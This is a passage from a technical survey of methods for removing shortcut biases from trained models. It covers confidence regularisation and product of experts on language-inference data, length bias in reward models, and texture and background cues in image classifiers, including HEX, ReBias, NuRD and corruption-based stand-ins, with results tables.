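The main model learns to reproduce s instead of the original label. Suppose the teacher assigns 98% to "entailment" and 1% to each of the other two labels. If the bias-only model's score is 0.2, the target for "entailment" is still 95%. If the score is 0.9, the target falls to 44%, with 28% for each of the others. The most likely label stays the same, so the main model still learns the right answer from the example.

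Utama and colleagues compared this with the earlier methods, using the language network BERT. The results in the HANS column were obtained with a word-overlap model, and those in the other columns with a hypothesis-only model. The other columns show accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data and on a hard subset that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Learned-Mixin includes the entropy penalty, whose strength was taken from earlier work.

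| Training | HANS | Hard subset of MultiNLI | Ordinary MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.9% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Product of experts | 69.2% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 78.3% | 84.6% |

Confidence regularisation matched the product of experts on HANS and gained less on the hard subset, but it was the only one of the three methods that didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Part of its gain on HANS didn't depend on the cue. Training on the teacher's predictions without softening them raised accuracy there to 64.4%, which accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained.

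It worked less well on a dataset with very few exceptions. Utama and colleagues trained models to recognise duplicate questions from Quora, where word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of pairs. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs with similar words, most of which are not duplicates. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 96.9% of the duplicates and 9.8% of the non-duplicates correctly. These figures were 71.0% and 49.9% with the product of experts, and 91.0% and 19.8% with confidence regularisation. So the product of experts largely replaced one kind of error with another, and confidence regularisation changed rather little. The bias-only model was very confident on 53% of the training pairs, compared with 12% in MultiNLI, so most of the softened labels were close to 50–50 and gave the model little to learn from.

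All these bias-only models require someone to know the cue. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) replaces them with a copy of the main network trained briefly on a small random sample, on the assumption that it will learn simple cues first. This raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to between 67.7% and 68.6% for the three methods tested, almost as much as a word-overlap model did. Such a network is likely to capture several biases at once, but using it also reduces the influence of more training examples than using a model of one known cue.

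### Length and style in reward-model data

Reward models have cues that are even easier to extract. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers labelled with people's preferences. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the model may learn to reward length itself. A program can measure length by counting characters, so no classifier is needed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers in the same way.

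*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models length bias explicitly while training reward models. It splits the reward for an answer into a quality term and a length term, where the length term is a constant ρ times the answer's length. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

σ(q₁ − q₂ + ρ(len₁ − len₂))

where q is the quality term and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. This is a product of experts, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The bias-only model is σ(ρ(len₁ − len₂)), and the quality term is the main model.

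For example, suppose an answer wins 70% of the time when it is 100 words longer than its rival. This corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, so ρ is 0.0085 per word. Before the quality term has learned anything, the combined model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning. The training signal is 0.7 if the shorter answer wins and 0.3 if the longer one wins, so the quality term learns more from each pair in which length predicts the wrong winner. The method also samples the training pairs to reduce the imbalance towards longer answers.

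Length is a doubtful bias variable, however, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that tested length-balanced data and a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. Both methods weakened the correlation between reward and length but also lowered accuracy in predicting people's preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

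*One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore aims only to stop length from affecting rewards among equally correct answers. Rewards may still vary with length overall. This goal resembles the weaker penalty described earlier, which compares only examples with the same label. The paper tests it on school mathematics questions, where both short and wordy answers can be correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead changes the data by rewriting answers to add a suspect feature and including pairs in which the rewritten answer is the one to reject. This is practical for text because a language model can add padding or flattery.

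## Why textures and backgrounds are hard to enumerate

A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't measure the texture in a photograph as directly. Bahng and colleagues argue that a bias predictor for texture would have to be either a classifier, which needs a list of all possible textures, or a regression, which needs an embedding that describes every texture as a set of numbers. They consider both infeasible, but say so in a single sentence without elaborating. The case against a list is strong, but an embedding is fairly easy to compute, and the difficulty is in using it.

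### No agreed list

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that the mix of local patterns is about the same everywhere. Grass and gravel fit this definition. A single bottle doesn't, but many bottles side by side do, and the study uses pictures of them as its "bottle" texture. Whether something is a texture therefore depends on scale, so a pebble beach can be a collection of objects when seen from one metre away but a texture when seen from twenty.

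Anyone writing a list of textures must also decide how finely to divide them. As with the "everything else" values described earlier, weights can't remove an association within an entry. If "sand" is one entry, for example, the camels might mostly stand on dry sand and the cows on wet sand. Splitting the entry would solve this, but the same question then arises for coarse and fine sand.

In *StyleAugment*, Chun and Park (2021) also describe natural textures as difficult to sort into predefined sets, but Chun also co-wrote the paper by Bahng and colleagues, so this is not an independent opinion. When Bahng and colleagues needed texture labels for a test, they used an algorithm to sort images into nine clusters. They named two of these clusters "Face" and "Eye", which are parts of animals rather than textures.

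### More groups than images can fill

Even with a fixed list of 1,000 textures, combining them with ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a million groups for 1.28 million training photographs. If the photographs fell into these groups completely at random, about 28% of the groups (e^−1.28) would be empty. Any association between class and texture increases that share, so overlap fails.

The weights are also unreliable in groups that do contain photographs. If all classes and all textures are equally common, the formula p(y) p(b) / p(y, b) gives each photograph in a group of n the weight 1.28/n. If texture and class are also unrelated, every photograph should have a weight of 1. But by chance, some groups will contain one photograph and others three, so their photographs will get weights of 1.28 and 0.43. Group DRO would do worse, because the group with the highest loss would often be a single photograph,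 quite possibly mislabelled.

A shorter list, such as the 50 values considered earlier, would make the groups larger but leave more biases inside its entries.

### Describing texture by numbers

An embedding avoids the list. A common choice is the Gram matrix, which Bahng and colleagues used for their clusters. It starts from one layer of a trained image network. Each channel of the layer responds to a local pattern, such as a vertical edge or a green patch, and has a value F_i(p) at every position p in the image. The matrix is

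G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

The entry G_ij is large if patterns i and j are strong in the same places. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so the matrix doesn't record where those places are. The matrix is symmetric, so a layer with 64 channels gives 64 × 65 / 2, or 2,080, distinct entries.

Any standard network can produce these numbers, so calling it "infeasible" to compute an embedding is too strong. But hardly any two photographs have the same 2,080 numbers. To estimate how common a texture is among cows, one has to pool similar textures, and the task of recognising cows doesn't determine which textures are similar. One could measure similarity by the ordinary distance between two matrices, but if higher contrast doubles every channel's values, all the entries quadruple. Two photographs of the same lawn, in sun and in shade, could then be far apart. Chun and Park describe texture by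 only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. This gives 128 numbers for 64 channels, but some textures with different Gram matrices would count as identical.

Results in *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much a natural distance between values helps. The models in this study predicted quantities such as a person's age. Continuous labels like these have no natural groups, only bins that someone chooses, and some bins are empty. But neighbouring values are informative about each other. In one experiment, a model predicted the angle of a rotated digit, and each background colour usually came with a certain range of angles. The error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the usual range for its colour. When the label was the digit's identity instead, the model failed on nearly all the unusual combinations, however far they were from the usual ones.

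Xu and colleagues therefore smooth the counts before turning them into weights. The smoothed count for each bin combines its own count with those for neighbouring label values and other values of the bias variable, giving more weight to bias values with similar label distributions. The next table shows the mean absolute error (lower is better) for ordinary training, plain inverse-frequency weights and L-MDS, one version of this method.

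| Label (bias variable) | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weights | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a portrait (ethnicity) | 7.39 | 8.42 | 7.30 |
| Temperature from a webcam image (camera) | 3.68 | 4.25 | 3.54 |
| Poverty index from a satellite image (country) | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.486 |
| Running time of a program (programming language) | 268.7 | 253.7 | 243.4 |

Plain weights did worse than ordinary training on three of the four tasks, as one would expect when many bins contain few examples. Smoothing helped on all four, but only slightly on the first three. Taking the square root of the plain weights, which only makes them milder, gave 7.31 for age and 3.53 for temperature, so the smoothing itself may have contributed little on those two tasks.

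Even this modest benefit would be harder to obtain for textures. The number 30 is closer to 31 than to 60, but grass, fur and gravel have no such order. Also, only the label was continuous in these experiments, and the bias variable was still a labelled list with between 5 and 47 values.

### When texture predicts the label too well

In one respect, the argument of Bahng and colleagues requires more than reweighting needs. The weight p(y)/p(y|b) depends on the texture b only through p(y|b), so two textures with the same class probabilities get the same weights and don't need to be told apart. A bias-only model that turns a Gram matrix into class probabilities would be enough, without a list of textures or a hand-chosen distance.

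The obstacle is that such a model would predict the label too well. Geirhos and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a linear classifier using a network's Gram matrices is almost as accurate on ImageNet as the network itself. They also tested BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches without using the patches' relative positions. With 9 × 9 pixel patches, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time.

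Suppose that, for each texture, a texture-only model gives 90% to one ImageNet class and 1% to each of ten others, and that these probabilities are accurate. A photograph from the favoured class gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.9, or 0.0011, and a photograph from one of the others gets 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. The tenth of the photographs whose texture is unusual for their class would carry 91% of the total weight. The balanced collection should contain every texture with all 1,000 classes, but each texture occurs with only 11, so the average weight would be 0.011 instead of 1. This is the overlap problem again, and a better embedding can't solve it.

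One difficulty is that texture often helps identify the class, like the frog's skin pattern mentioned earlier. If the classes are equally common, a collection in which texture and class are independent has as many furry frogs as furry dogs, and few people would want a classifier trained for that collection.

Such images can be generated, though. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This takes a large sample of styles but no list of textures. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for one trained on the original photographs. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the photographs gave 76.7%.

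Chun and Park object that paintings look too different from photographs, so they take the style from another photograph in the same training batch. They give each channel of one image the mean and standard deviation it has in the other. For example, a globefish may appear to swim in a grass field while still being labelled as a fish. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%, and from 88.8% to 92.6% on a test that gives more weight to rare combinations of texture and class. But Learning from Failure scored 93.2% and 92.0% in the same comparison without restyling any images, so the advantage over other debiasing methods is small.

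### Subtracting a texture descriptor

Another option is to leave the data unchanged and remove texture information from what the network computes. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) did this with the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a descriptor from the 1970s. This matrix records how often a pixel with grey level k has a neighbour with grey level l in a given direction (*Supervised Texture Segmentation*, 2016). The usual directions are horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals, and researchers often reduce each matrix to a few summary figures, such as contrast and entropy.

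For example, in an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, every horizontal pair of neighbours consists of a black and a white pixel, and every vertical pair matches. If the image is enlarged so that the stripes are two pixels wide, half of the horizontal pairs also match, which changes the matrix even though the pattern is the same. *Object Recognition System Design in Computer Vision* (2013) warns that classification based on such features is typically vulnerable to changes in resolution.

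Wang and colleagues reduce images to 16 grey levels, which gives a matrix of 256 entries, and replace the exact counts with an approximation that a network can tune during training. They wanted the descriptor to capture texture and little else, so they tested it by training a simple classifier on the descriptors of digits from four datasets with different visual styles. The classifier identified the source dataset in 69% to 74% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, but the digit in only 14% to 16%, compared with 10% by chance.

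Their method, HEX, computes two sets of class scores for each batch of training images. F_A uses both the ordinary features and the texture descriptor, and F_G uses the texture descriptor alone. HEX then trains the network on

F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A

This is the part of the scores F_A that a linear regression on the texture scores F_G doesn't explain. At test time, the network runs with the texture input set to zero.

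In an example with four photographs, a cow and a camel stand on grass, and another cow and camel stand on sand. The network's scores for "cow" are 3, 1, −1 and −3, in that order, so the network relies on the ground more than on the animal. The texture score is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Regressing the network's scores on the texture scores gives a coefficient of 2. Subtracting twice the texture score from the network's scores leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, which depend only on the animal.

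When the data are biased, the subtraction also removes useful evidence. Suppose the network correctly gives every cow 1 and every camel −1, but 95% of each animal's photographs show its usual ground. The texture score then correlates with the correct answers, so the regression subtracts 0.9 times the texture score. This leaves a cow on grass with 0.1 and a cow on sand with 1.9. Both scores still have the right sign, but HEX has removed most of the score for a cow on its usual ground.

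Wang and colleagues tested HEX on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each time, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy over the four tests was 70.2% with HEX and 67.0% for the same network without it. They acknowledge that the descriptor picks up some image content, which slightly lowers accuracy on standard handwritten digits, and that performance can fluctuate dramatically during training. They also acknowledge that the formula needs more images in a batch than there are classes, which for ImageNet would mean over 1,000.

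Bahng and colleagues later tried HEX on Biased MNIST, where the cue is the colour of the background. The table shows unbiased accuracy.

| Training images with their digit's usual colour | Ordinary training | HEX |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 19.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 16.6% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Average | 51.2% | 18.0% |

HEX can't be expected to help much here, because a grey-level descriptor doesn't distinguish two colours of equal brightness, but that doesn't explain why it did so much harm. Average accuracy on biased test data also fell, from 100% to 74.1%, so the network became worse at using the colour as well as the digit. Perhaps the regression removed part of the digits' shape along with the texture, or perhaps training was unstable. The result isn't a fair test of HEX on texture, which it was built for, because the bias here is colour. It does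 show that choosing a descriptor for the wrong cue can leave the bias in place and may also damage the signal.

### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are also hard to enumerate because one image contains many cues at once. Behind a cow there may be grass, a fence, trees, a tractor and a farmer, and each can be associated with the label. Twenty such details, each present or absent, have more than a million possible combinations. A few of these are common, and most occur once or never. Some background cues are also textures. Bahng and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a swan by the water around it.

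One practical answer is to borrow a list made for another purpose. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop video networks from predicting an action from its setting. For example, a network might label a video of a man singing on a baseball field as "playing baseball". Most action datasets have no scene labels, so they used the predictions of a network trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene, as labels.

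The features of such a scene network carry a lot of information about actions. A linear classifier using them identified the action in 59.7% of UCF101 videos, compared with 1% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may not come from the scene, because the frames also show the people and what they are holding.

The training set had 200 actions and 76,103 videos. With 365 scenes, that makes 73,000 groups, or about one video per group on average, so reweighting by group would not have worked. Choi and colleagues instead used the adversarial training described earlier, with the scene as the bias variable, which doesn't require every action to occur in every scene. As with other penalties on biased data, it can discourage useful features, because features that correctly identify swimming also suggest a pool or the sea.

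A fixed list also has gaps. A scene labelled "classroom" may or may not contain a whiteboard, which could by itself lead a network to answer "giving a lecture". Choi and colleagues covered such cues with a second penalty that uses no list. They ran a person detector on the video and filled each person's bounding box with the frame's average colour. They then trained the network to be as uncertain as possible about the action in this masked video, by maximising the entropy of its predictions, −Σ_k p_k log p_k. This penalty treats anything outside the boxes as a bias cue, even if nobody has thought to list it.

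This replaces the list of backgrounds with a way of locating the signal, much as Puli and colleagues did when they used the border of an image as the cue. It works well when the signal is in one place, but less well when the signal extends beyond the box. A tennis racket held at arm's length, for example, may be part of what makes the action tennis. Choi and colleagues report consistent improvements when they transferred the debiased network to other datasets and tasks. However, masking does not help with texture bias, because an object's texture covers the object itself.

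### How strongly networks rely on texture

The effort is worthwhile only if networks rely on texture. The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used style transfer to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and three other networks chose it between 57.1% and 82.8% of the time. The preference for texture depended on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted version of ImageNet chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original.

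Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation on three grounds:

- The transferred "texture" also contained colours and pieces of contour, so a network that chose it may have been responding to those.
- It covered the whole image including the background, while the shape appeared only once, which gave the texture more influence on networks that add up evidence across the image.
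- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A more basic objection is that a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network relies on either of them in ordinary images. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid destroys local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

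| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on images with little texture but lost most of it on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend on local shape, and that better training considerably reduces this dependence.

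The comparison between texture and local shape isn't quite even, though, because by the study's own measures the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may affect the networks. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches ranked the right class in its top five for 86.4% of ImageNet images. Pieces of that size therefore contain plenty of information about the class, so the unfamiliar edges may account for part of ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy.

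Both studies fit the view that ordinary networks of that generation rely heavily on small local patterns. They differ on whether to call these patterns texture or shape, and a definition that counts a row of bottles as a texture allows either label. The difference matters for debiasing because, if a network recognises dogs by their eyes and noses, even a complete list of textures would miss the cue.

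How much texture matters also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, reducing the texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets. Many classes in these images, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by texture-like patterns, so treating texture as the bias would remove information the model needs to recognise them.

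## Biased models as stand-ins for a bias label

Nobody can list every texture, but it is easy to build a network that relies mostly on texture. The predictions of this deliberately biased model can then be used in place of labels for the bias variable b. Researchers have built such models by restricting a network's architecture, input or training, and each restriction relies on a different assumption about how the cue differs from the signal.

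### Restricting the architecture

In ReBias, Bahng and colleagues restrict the biased network's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a single unit in the last layer before the network averages over positions. For photographs, the biased network is a BagNet with a receptive field of 43 pixels, so it can recognise fur or grass but not how the parts of a dog fit together. The main network is a ResNet-18 with a receptive field of 435 pixels, wider than a standard 224-pixel image. For video, the biased network processes one frame at a time, while the main network's receptive field spans 19 frames.

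Let G be the set of all functions g that the restricted architecture can learn. Ideally, G meets two conditions:

- Recall: whatever the joint distribution of cues and inputs, some g in G approximates p(b|x).
- Precision: for every g in G, the output g(x) is independent of the signal s once the cue b is known.

A network with a one-pixel receptive field fails the recall condition for textures, because it can't distinguish grass from a green jumper. If the receptive field is as wide as a cow, the network can recognise the cow and so fails the precision condition. Bahng and colleagues accept that in practice G will miss some of the bias and capture some of the signal, so they use the biased network only in a penalty. That way, the main network doesn't have to ignore everything that G captures.

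ReBias penalises statistical dependence between the features of the two networks. It does not reweight examples, so no photograph gets an extreme weight when its texture is rare for its class.

ReBias measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of images. A function k gives the similarity of two images' features. It is 1 if the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. HSIC is large when the pairs that are similar in one network's features are also similar in the other's. For m images, a simple version is

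HSIC(f, g) = Σ_ij F_ij G_ij / (m − 1)²

where F_ij is k(f(x_i), f(x_j)) minus the average similarity of image i to all the images, and G_ij is the same quantity for g. With the k that Bahng and colleagues use, the exact HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. In training, they use a corrected estimate that leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

If g classifies the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels by the ground, HSIC can be calculated with a simple k that compares the networks' answers and is 1 for the same answer and 0 for different ones. HSIC is 0.25 if the main network also classifies by the ground. If the main network recognises every animal correctly, HSIC is still 0.20, because 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground. A perfect classifier would bring HSIC to zero only in a balanced collection. Like other penalties on biased data, this one therefore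 penalises correct answers, though slightly less than it penalises use of the ground. Applying it to features instead of answers is less restrictive, since two cows can have different features and still get the same answer.

The full objective is

min_f { L(f) + λ max_g [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)] }

where L is the classification loss, and Bahng and colleagues set both λ and λ_g to 1. For each batch of images, training alternates between two updates:

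1. It changes the main network f to reduce its classification loss plus HSIC.
2. It changes the biased network g to reduce its own classification loss minus HSIC.

The second update trains g to predict the label from the cue while staying as dependent on f as possible. Without this update, f could become independent of one particular biased network and still use the cue in another way.

Bahng and colleagues define independence exactly only for linear models with normally distributed inputs. Two such models with a single output each are independent when their weight vectors are orthogonal, after allowing for correlations between the inputs. For deep networks they offer an interpretation instead of a theorem. The penalty pushes two images' features in f apart if g gives the images similar features, and draws them together if g separates the images. This usefully pushes a cow on grass away from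 a camel on grass, but it also pushes apart two cows on grass, which the classification loss has to counteract.

### Results on coloured digits

On Biased MNIST, the biased network has the same four layers as the main one, but its filters cover a single pixel instead of 7 × 7. It nearly meets both conditions here, with 100% biased accuracy and 10% unbiased accuracy, the same as guessing.

*RC2020 Report* (Chakraborty and Das, 2021) repeated the experiment with the original code. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) ran ReBias with a ResNet-18 as the main network. The table shows unbiased accuracy from all three papers, with standard errors over three runs for the original results.

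| Images with their digit's usual colour | Bahng and colleagues: ordinary | Bahng and colleagues: ReBias | Chakraborty and Das: ordinary | Chakraborty and Das: ReBias | Han and colleagues: ordinary | Han and colleagues: ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1 ± 0.1% | 88.1 ± 0.6% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| 99.5% | 72.1 ± 1.9% | 76.0 ± 0.6% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 58.0% | 76.0% |
| 99.7% | 33.4 ± 12.1% | 64.2 ± 0.8% | 48.6% | 62.0% | – | – |
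| 99.9% | 10.4 ± 0.5% | 22.7 ± 0.4% | 10.2% | 21.1% | 17.4% | 37.5% |

The largest gain in the original paper, from 33.4% to 64.2%, is uncertain because ordinary training varied so much between runs. Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original ones, but their figure for ordinary training at this level is 15 points higher. That difference is compatible with a standard error of 12.1. Their gain is 13 points, compared with 31 in the original paper.

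With the original networks, ReBias didn't help at a 99.0% association. Chakraborty and Das also tried weaker associations, from 98% down to 85%, and ordinary training beat ReBias by 0.1 to 0.3 points each time. But with a ResNet-18, ReBias gained almost 8 points at the 99.0% association. In all three papers, ReBias's accuracy was about 88% at the 99.0% association and 76% at 99.5%, so the size of the gain depended on how badly ordinary training did.

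ReBias still helps when 99.9% of the training images have their digit's usual colour. Exact weights would work poorly here, because only about 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images have an unusual colour, and about half of the 90 unusual pairs of digit and colour would have no image to weight. Even so, the problem is far from solved at an accuracy of 23% or 38%.

Bahng and colleagues also tested RUBi, an earlier method that uses a biased model's output to adjust the main model's predictions during training. RUBi was more accurate than ReBias at the 99.5% and 99.0% bias levels, scoring 90.4% and 93.6%. In the reproduction, it scored 65.8% and 84.4%, below ordinary training, so its ranking is unclear.

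### Results on photographs and video

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues used the nine-class version of ImageNet and averaged unbiased accuracy over combinations of class and texture cluster. They also tested on ImageNet-A. For video, they trained on ten actions from Kinetics and tested on the same actions in Mimetics, where mime artists perform them without the usual objects or settings. The next table includes standard errors over three runs.

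| Method | ImageNet, biased | ImageNet, unbiased | ImageNet-A | Kinetics | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8 ± 0.6% | 88.8 ± 0.6% | 24.9 ± 1.1% | 54.5 ± 3.2% | 18.9 ± 0.4% |
| Biased network alone | 67.7 ± 0.3% | 65.9 ± 0.3% | 18.8 ± 1.1% | 50.7 ± 3.3% | 18.4 ± 2.3% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 64.1 ± 4.0% | 62.7 ± 3.1% | 15.0 ± 1.6% | 12.3 ± 2.3% | 11.4 ± 0.4% |
| RUBi | 90.5 ± 0.3% | 88.6 ± 0.4% | 27.7 ± 2.1% | 22.4 ± 2.0% | 13.4 ± 1.5% |
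| ReBias | 91.9 ± 1.7% | 90.5 ± 1.7% | 29.6 ± 1.6% | 55.8 ± 3.1% | 22.4 ± 1.3% |

The gain in unbiased accuracy on ImageNet, from 88.8% to 90.5%, is no larger than the standard error of the ReBias figure. The gains on ImageNet-A (4.7 points) and Mimetics (3.5 points) are more convincing, because each is about two and a half times its combined standard error. But the 22.4% accuracy on Mimetics is still low for a choice among ten actions.

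The choice of optimiser affects accuracy about as much as ReBias does. The appendix quotes a second set of ReBias runs, in which replacing the Adam optimiser with a variant called AdamP raised unbiased accuracy on ImageNet from 92.6% to 94.5%. The 92.6% is already 2.1 points above the figure in the main table, although both used Adam.

Learned-Mixin, the method of Clark and colleagues that did well on language tasks, did poorly on ImageNet, where its biased accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary training. On Biased MNIST, it scored between 2.9% and 33.6%, with almost no correct answers for digits in their usual colour. The main model may have learned to cancel the biased model's predictions, as Clark and colleagues found with a product of experts. For video, Bahng and colleagues suspect that changing the model's outputs during training prevents it from converging on such a hard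 task.

The comparison may also be unfair to Learned-Mixin. Chakraborty and Das report that the released code omits the core of the original method, which is combining the two models' predictions. They also found that the code's version of RUBi differs from the original. Bahng and colleagues had to adapt both methods from language to images.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet result for ReBias. Training failed after the first pass through the data because the gradients grew without limit. Their graphics card could fit only 16 images per batch, compared with 128 in the original. HSIC compares images within a batch, so each batch gave it 120 pairs instead of 8,128. Summing gradients over eight small batches didn't help, because it adds no comparisons between batches. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. But batch size can't explain every difference.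 Ordinary training reached only 5.9% on ImageNet-A in the reproduction, compared with 24.9% in the original.

### Restricting the input

A standard network can also serve as the biased model if it receives only a part of the image that doesn't show the object. Puli and colleagues do this in NuRD, whose theory is described above. They use the border of the image as b, so nobody has to annotate what it contains. They train a network to predict the label y from the border and weight each example by p(y)/p(y|b).

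The network could memorise its training borders and give every true label a probability near 1, which would make all the weights about equal. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues use cross-fitting, where each example's weight comes from a network that was not trained on that example.

The border is 14 pixels wide in the 224 × 224 Waterbirds images and 4 pixels wide in the 32 × 32 chest X-rays. The X-rays come from two collections, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. A scanner can leave traces across the whole image, including the border, while the signs of pneumonia are in the lungs. A third dataset contains coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, with the most intense pixel as the cue. The digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so a model that ignores colour cannot score higher than that.

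In all three datasets, 90% of training examples were bias-aligned, and 90% of test examples were bias-conflicting. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | NuRD with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 61% |

On Waterbirds, NuRD closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained on balanced data, which scored 90%. On the X-rays, accuracy rose from worse than guessing to somewhat better than guessing. On data like the training set, NuRD was less accurate than ordinary training, scoring 85% instead of 91% on Waterbirds and 75% instead of 89% on the X-rays.

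Puli and colleagues chose the training settings on held-out training data weighted the same way, so they needed no labels for b even for validation, which is an advantage over most methods in this field. They also tried generating new images with random pairs of label and border instead of weighting the existing ones. This version scored 41% on the X-rays, and on Waterbirds its classifiers did no better than chance on real images.

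An image's border is a good stand-in for a bias label if it shows the cue but not the signal. The border shows part of the signal when a bird's wing reaches the edge of the picture, and it misses the cue when the pond behind the bird is too small to reach the edge.

### Corrupting the signal

Masking the object is one way to destroy the signal. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) test several others in *Nuisances via Negativa*. They train a network to predict the label from the corrupted images and reason that any accuracy above chance must come from the bias. This still requires knowing what the signal looks like, but not what the biasing cue is.

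As a simple example of a corruption, suppose each input is a list of three numbers that are equal except that one has the opposite sign, such as (−z, z, z). The label is the position of the odd one out, and the cue is z. Shuffling the list removes the information about the original position, but z can still be recovered from the product of the three numbers.

An ideal corruption T(x) meets two conditions similar to precision and recall. Once b is known, T(x) gives no information about the signal, and once T(x) is known, b gives no further information about the label. Then p(y|T(x)) can replace p(y|b) in the weights without changing the balanced distribution. If the conditions hold only roughly, the total difference between the two weighted distributions is at most mε. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between p(y|T(x)) and p(y|b), and m is a bound on the root mean square of 1/p(y|T(x)),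 both measured on balanced data. So the guarantee weakens when the stand-in gives some true labels very low probabilities. In practice, one can't check ε because calculating it would require labels for b.

The experiments used four corruptions for images:

- cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them;
- masking the centre;
- removing low frequencies, which leaves edges and fine detail;
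- removing the brightest pixels.

The last two were designed for X-rays, because the heart appears as a bright area with little internal variation. The task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from the same two collections as before, with the association reversed at test time. For comparison, the study also tried random cropping and random noise, which don't target the signal. All the versions in the table use NuRD's weights without its additional penalty.

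| Input to the biased model | Waterbirds | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| True background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Centre masked | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Brightest pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| Random noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions did as well as the true background label. Waterbirds is an easy test, though, since even random noise gave most of the gain. The methods differed more on the X-rays, where masking the centre closed 82% of the gap to the true hospital label and removing bright pixels closed only 35%. Random crops did worse than ordinary training, probably because many of them still showed the heart.

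Masking the centre of the Waterbirds images leaves the same border that NuRD used. This approach scored 86.9% with weights alone, while the NuRD experiment, which included the penalty, scored 83%. The experiments differ in other details, but the penalty doesn't seem necessary here.

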